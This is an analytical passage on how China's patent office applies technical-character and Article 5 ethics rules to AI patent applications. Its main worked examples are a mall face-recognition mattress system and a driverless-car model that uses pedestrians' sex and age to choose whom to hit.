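CNIPA never identifies the technical features in the customer-service system. It calls the allocation of requests between humans and a chatbot a technical problem, but call-centre supervisors deal with the same problem. The network must also predict which requests a chatbot can handle, which depends largely on what customers want and how they express it. This is as far from a law of nature as coupon use, which CNIPA accepts as technical in the Examination Guidelines.

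The example fits the requirement only if managing a workforce becomes a technical problem once software does it, and CNIPA does not explain why it should. The applicant sets out to relieve overloaded staff, which the shop could also do by hiring more people. CNIPA's view is still arguable, because one of the two destinations for requests is software and the system makes better use of it. If both destinations were servers, sending requests to the less busy one would be ordinary load balancing, which most engineers would call technical.

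## Legal and ethical limits: face recognition in a shop and a driverless car's choice of victim

CNIPA can refuse a patent on an AI invention even if it is technical, well described and inventive. Article 5 of the Patent Law bars patents on inventions that break the law, offend public morality or harm the public interest.

The article doesn't say which laws count. *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* (Xu, 2026) describes how examiners applied the provision before the 2026 amendment. They mostly asked whether the product, or the method of making it, was itself a crime or led directly to one, as with counterfeit money, gambling machines and forged documents. They did not check an invention against every law. They treated human cloning as offensive to public morality, and products that could disable people as harmful to the public interest.

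AI systems rarely fit this pattern. The same face recognition system can be lawful at a border crossing and unlawful in a shop, depending on why the operator installed it and what people agreed to.

### A chapter without an example

The trial guidance ends with an ethics chapter of less than a page, where CNIPA tells applicants who use a model in a particular field to consider whether that use could fall under Article 5. If the AI obtains or uses data, they should also check that the data is collected, stored and processed lawfully, and that its source, the setting in which they use it, the security arrangements and the rules for its use comply with the law.

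CNIPA gives no example or procedure. A hospital that trained a model on patient records would learn that it needs a lawful source for them, but not whether to describe that source in the application or what an examiner would do if the hospital left it out.

CNIPA hints at its aim in the first chapter, where it says applicants need guidance on how to write about legal and ethical issues, so as to steer AI toward good. In its FAQ, CNIPA adds that the ethics chapter promotes AI that puts people first. Drafting is an odd place to start if the concern is what AI systems do to people, but it is the part a patent office controls.

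### From advice to an examination step

The 2026 amendment made this advice a rule for examiners. CNIPA added a section on Article 5 to the part of the Examination Guidelines on algorithms and business methods. An invention of this type cannot receive a patent if its data collection, label management, rule setting or recommendation decisions include anything that breaks the law, offends public morality or harms the public interest.

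In its note on the amendment, CNIPA says this adds criteria for AI ethics. But the new section mostly repeats the wording of Article 5, so examiners will have to look for the criteria in the two accompanying examples.

The section comes before the two on eligibility, and Kilpatrick calls it a threshold that examiners may consider independently of inventive step. CNIPA also changed the general examination rule to have examiners look at the description as well as the claims where necessary, so an applicant can't avoid the issue by claiming only the harmless parts of a system.

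CNIPA applies the amended manual to applications that were pending on 1 January 2026. This could be hard on applicants who filed in 2023, for example, because they had little reason to write about consent then and cannot add new content to their applications now.

In the April 2025 draft of the amendment, CNIPA also named content that goes against fairness and justice or involves discrimination and bias. It dropped those words from the final text without explaining why. The likely reason is that Article 5 has only three grounds, and unfairness isn't one of them. An examiner who objects to a biased model now has to show that the bias breaks a law or offends public morality. That may not be hard, at least for generative AI, because rules Xu cites forbid such services from discriminating by belief, nationality, sex or age.

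### Mattresses

One of the two examples is a system for selling mattresses in a shopping mall. The mattress displays have a camera and a face-recognition module. The software adjusts the image of a shopper's face to a standard pose, locates the face and extracts its features by principal component analysis, which reduces data to the few measures that vary most. It uses these features to identify the shopper. A central system then combines the shopper's identity with other data from the display to work out which mattresses the shopper likes, so that the shop can target its marketing.

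Without the cameras, the mattress system would look much like the coupon method in the same manual, which CNIPA accepts as technical. CNIPA refuses the mattress system because of the rules on cameras in public places. Article 26 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows equipment that takes images or identifies people in public places only if it is needed for public security, follows state rules and is marked by prominent notices. Whoever installs it may use the images and identities only for public security, unless each person gives separate consent to another use.

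CNIPA reasons that marketing mattresses is not necessary for public security, and that the system "clearly" collects shoppers' faces and identities without their noticing. The applicant also failed to show that the collection was lawful.

The word "clearly" matters because the applicant never says that the cameras are hidden. In the April 2025 draft, the claim specified that the system collected faces without customers' knowledge, and CNIPA objected that they had not consented. CNIPA removed that admission from the final version and instead inferred the secrecy, apparently from the aim of learning shoppers' *true* preferences. The change makes the example more realistic, since no sensible applicant would claim secret filming, but also harsher, because an applicant's silence about consent can now count against them.

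To fix this, Xu advises applicants to explain in the description how the system asks users for permission, receives their answer, and tells them why it needs sensitive data such as faces. If the system collects data in public, Xu advises adding that it does so only after a public notice. Kilpatrick recommends a statement on privacy law and fairness in every application that touches on AI. A general statement seems weaker than a described consent step, because an examiner can assess the step but has to take a promise of compliance on trust.

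Even a consent step may not be enough. Article 26 makes an exception for consent in its rule on using the images, but not in its rule on installing the equipment. On a strict reading, a mall can't put up identifying cameras for marketing even if every shopper agrees. CNIPA cites both rules but doesn't discuss this. The safest redesign would let shoppers identify themselves, for example by scanning a code at the display, but then the invention would no longer include face recognition.

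There is also a case for not refusing the system at all. Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulations, an invention does not count as breaking the law merely because the law prohibits its use. Whether the mattress system is lawful depends on how a shop runs it, which seems to be a question of use. CNIPA's own account of the new step supports this reading. CGTN's *China to tighten ethical review of AI patents* (2025) reports that Jiang Tong of CNIPA said the "implementation" of AI solutions must comply with the law, and gave data collection as an example.

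CNIPA could answer that this applicant claimed the forbidden use itself, cameras that identify shoppers in a mall for marketing, and described no lawful version. That is reasonable for this claim, but it would not justify refusing a claim to the recognition method alone.

### Other people's faces

That difference probably explains why CNIPA raises no such objection to its other examples with face images. In the face-feature network example, the applicant claims a way of processing a photograph, wherever it comes from. In the cancer example, the person being screened supplies blood tests along with a photograph, so they presumably know about it.

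CNIPA may also have left Article 5 out of these examples because it uses both to explain the disclosure requirement. The cancer model's training data included blood results and face images from many people, and CNIPA's summary doesn't mention their consent. If failing to mention consent were enough for a refusal, that application should have failed under Article 5 as well.

China's rules on face recognition also treat development more leniently than use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, which took effect on 1 June 2025, cover the use of the technology to identify people but not research or algorithm training (Hunton, *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2025). A note with the English translation calls this a loophole. The exemption applies only to these measures,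 so a developer may still have broken other laws in obtaining the training photographs.

### A car that chooses

The other example is a method of building an emergency model for a driverless car. The applicant collects records of the car's speed, its distance from obstacles in its own lane and the next one, and how those obstacles were moving. If the obstacles are pedestrians, the records include their sex and age. A deep-learning model takes these records as input and learns to output the path that vehicles took in past unavoidable collisions. When the car faces an unavoidable collision, the model chooses the car's path.

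CNIPA refuses the patent on grounds of public morality. It reasons that human lives have equal value and dignity whatever a person's age or sex, so using either to choose whom to protect and whom to hit conflicts with the public's belief in that equality. CNIPA adds that such choices would reinforce existing prejudice, make people worry about road safety and damage their trust in technology and social order. Those last concerns sound more like harm to the public interest, but CNIPA does not rely on that ground.

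The claim contains no rule for ranking people, such as sparing a child before a pensioner or a woman before a man. The model would learn any preference from the past paths, and it might learn to ignore age and sex if earlier drivers had swerved without regard to either. But the applicant describes the invention as using sex and age to determine who is protected and who is struck, and it is hard to think of another reason to include a pedestrian's sex. CNIPA can object to that purpose without knowing what the model would learn.

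An applicant could avoid the refusal by leaving out sex and age from the start. The car would still choose whom to hit, but based on speeds and distances, which CNIPA doesn't object to. The applicant might even be able to keep age for a different purpose, such as making the car brake earlier near children because they are more likely to run into the road. This would use age to prevent a collision rather than to choose a victim, and nothing in CNIPA's reasoning counts against it.

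Removing the two inputs would not guarantee equal treatment. The model would still receive each pedestrian's walking speed, and old people tend to walk more slowly. It could learn to treat slow walkers differently even without their ages. An examiner who reads only the application would be unlikely to notice, and CNIPA does not ask applicants to test for it.

Xu applies the same reasoning to medicine, arguing that CNIPA could not grant a patent on a system that recommends cheaper, less effective treatment to patients who seem unable to pay. That seems a fair extension of the car example. Xu's advice on labels is less convincing. Xu writes that a system that labels people as suspects by skin tone, region or clothing would be discriminatory, but that one that analyses facial muscle movements and compares them with a database would be ethically acceptable, because it reaches the label by technical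 means. A technical method can still be unfair, however, because if the database contains mostly people whom the police stopped for their appearance, the system could reproduce the same prejudice.

### What a refusal achieves

The main objection to refusing such patents is that a refusal doesn't stop anyone from using the invention, because a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. After a refusal, patent law doesn't prevent a shop or its competitors from installing the mattress system without paying the inventor. Only privacy law and its enforcement can stop them, as before.

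CNIPA's stated aim is broader than stopping particular systems. National Law Review reported that Jiang said in November 2025 that the new step would secure a "safety bottom line" and guide AI toward good. A state can reasonably decline to use patents to reward research into secretly watching shoppers. The effect on developers depends on how they make money. A firm that licenses its technology needs patents and may well change its plans. But a mattress chain that builds the system for its own shops gets most of the benefit from using it, so losing the patent should matter much less.

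Xu notes that countries differ on whether to deal with such questions during examination or in litigation after grant. Examination comes earlier and reaches every application, but examiners work from documents and have to judge matters outside their technical training. The mattress example is manageable because they can compare the system with a specific article of a law. For the car example, they have to know what the public believes. CNIPA states the public's view without citing evidence. It is surely right that the public objects to choosing a victim by sex, but many people would save a child before an adult, so the public may not object to every use of age.

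It is too early to say how strictly examiners will apply the new step. Xu cites no AI patent application that CNIPA has refused under Article 5, and CNIPA does not say whether its two examples come from real applications.

The larger weakness is that an applicant can satisfy the examiner without making the invention any safer. Xu advises that details such as the consent step can go in the description instead of the claims. The mattress claim would then cover the system even when customers are filmed secretly. CNIPA could insist on a consent step in the claim, but a competitor generally infringes only by using every feature of a claim. A shop that asked its customers for consent would therefore infringe the patent, while one that filmed them secretly would not.
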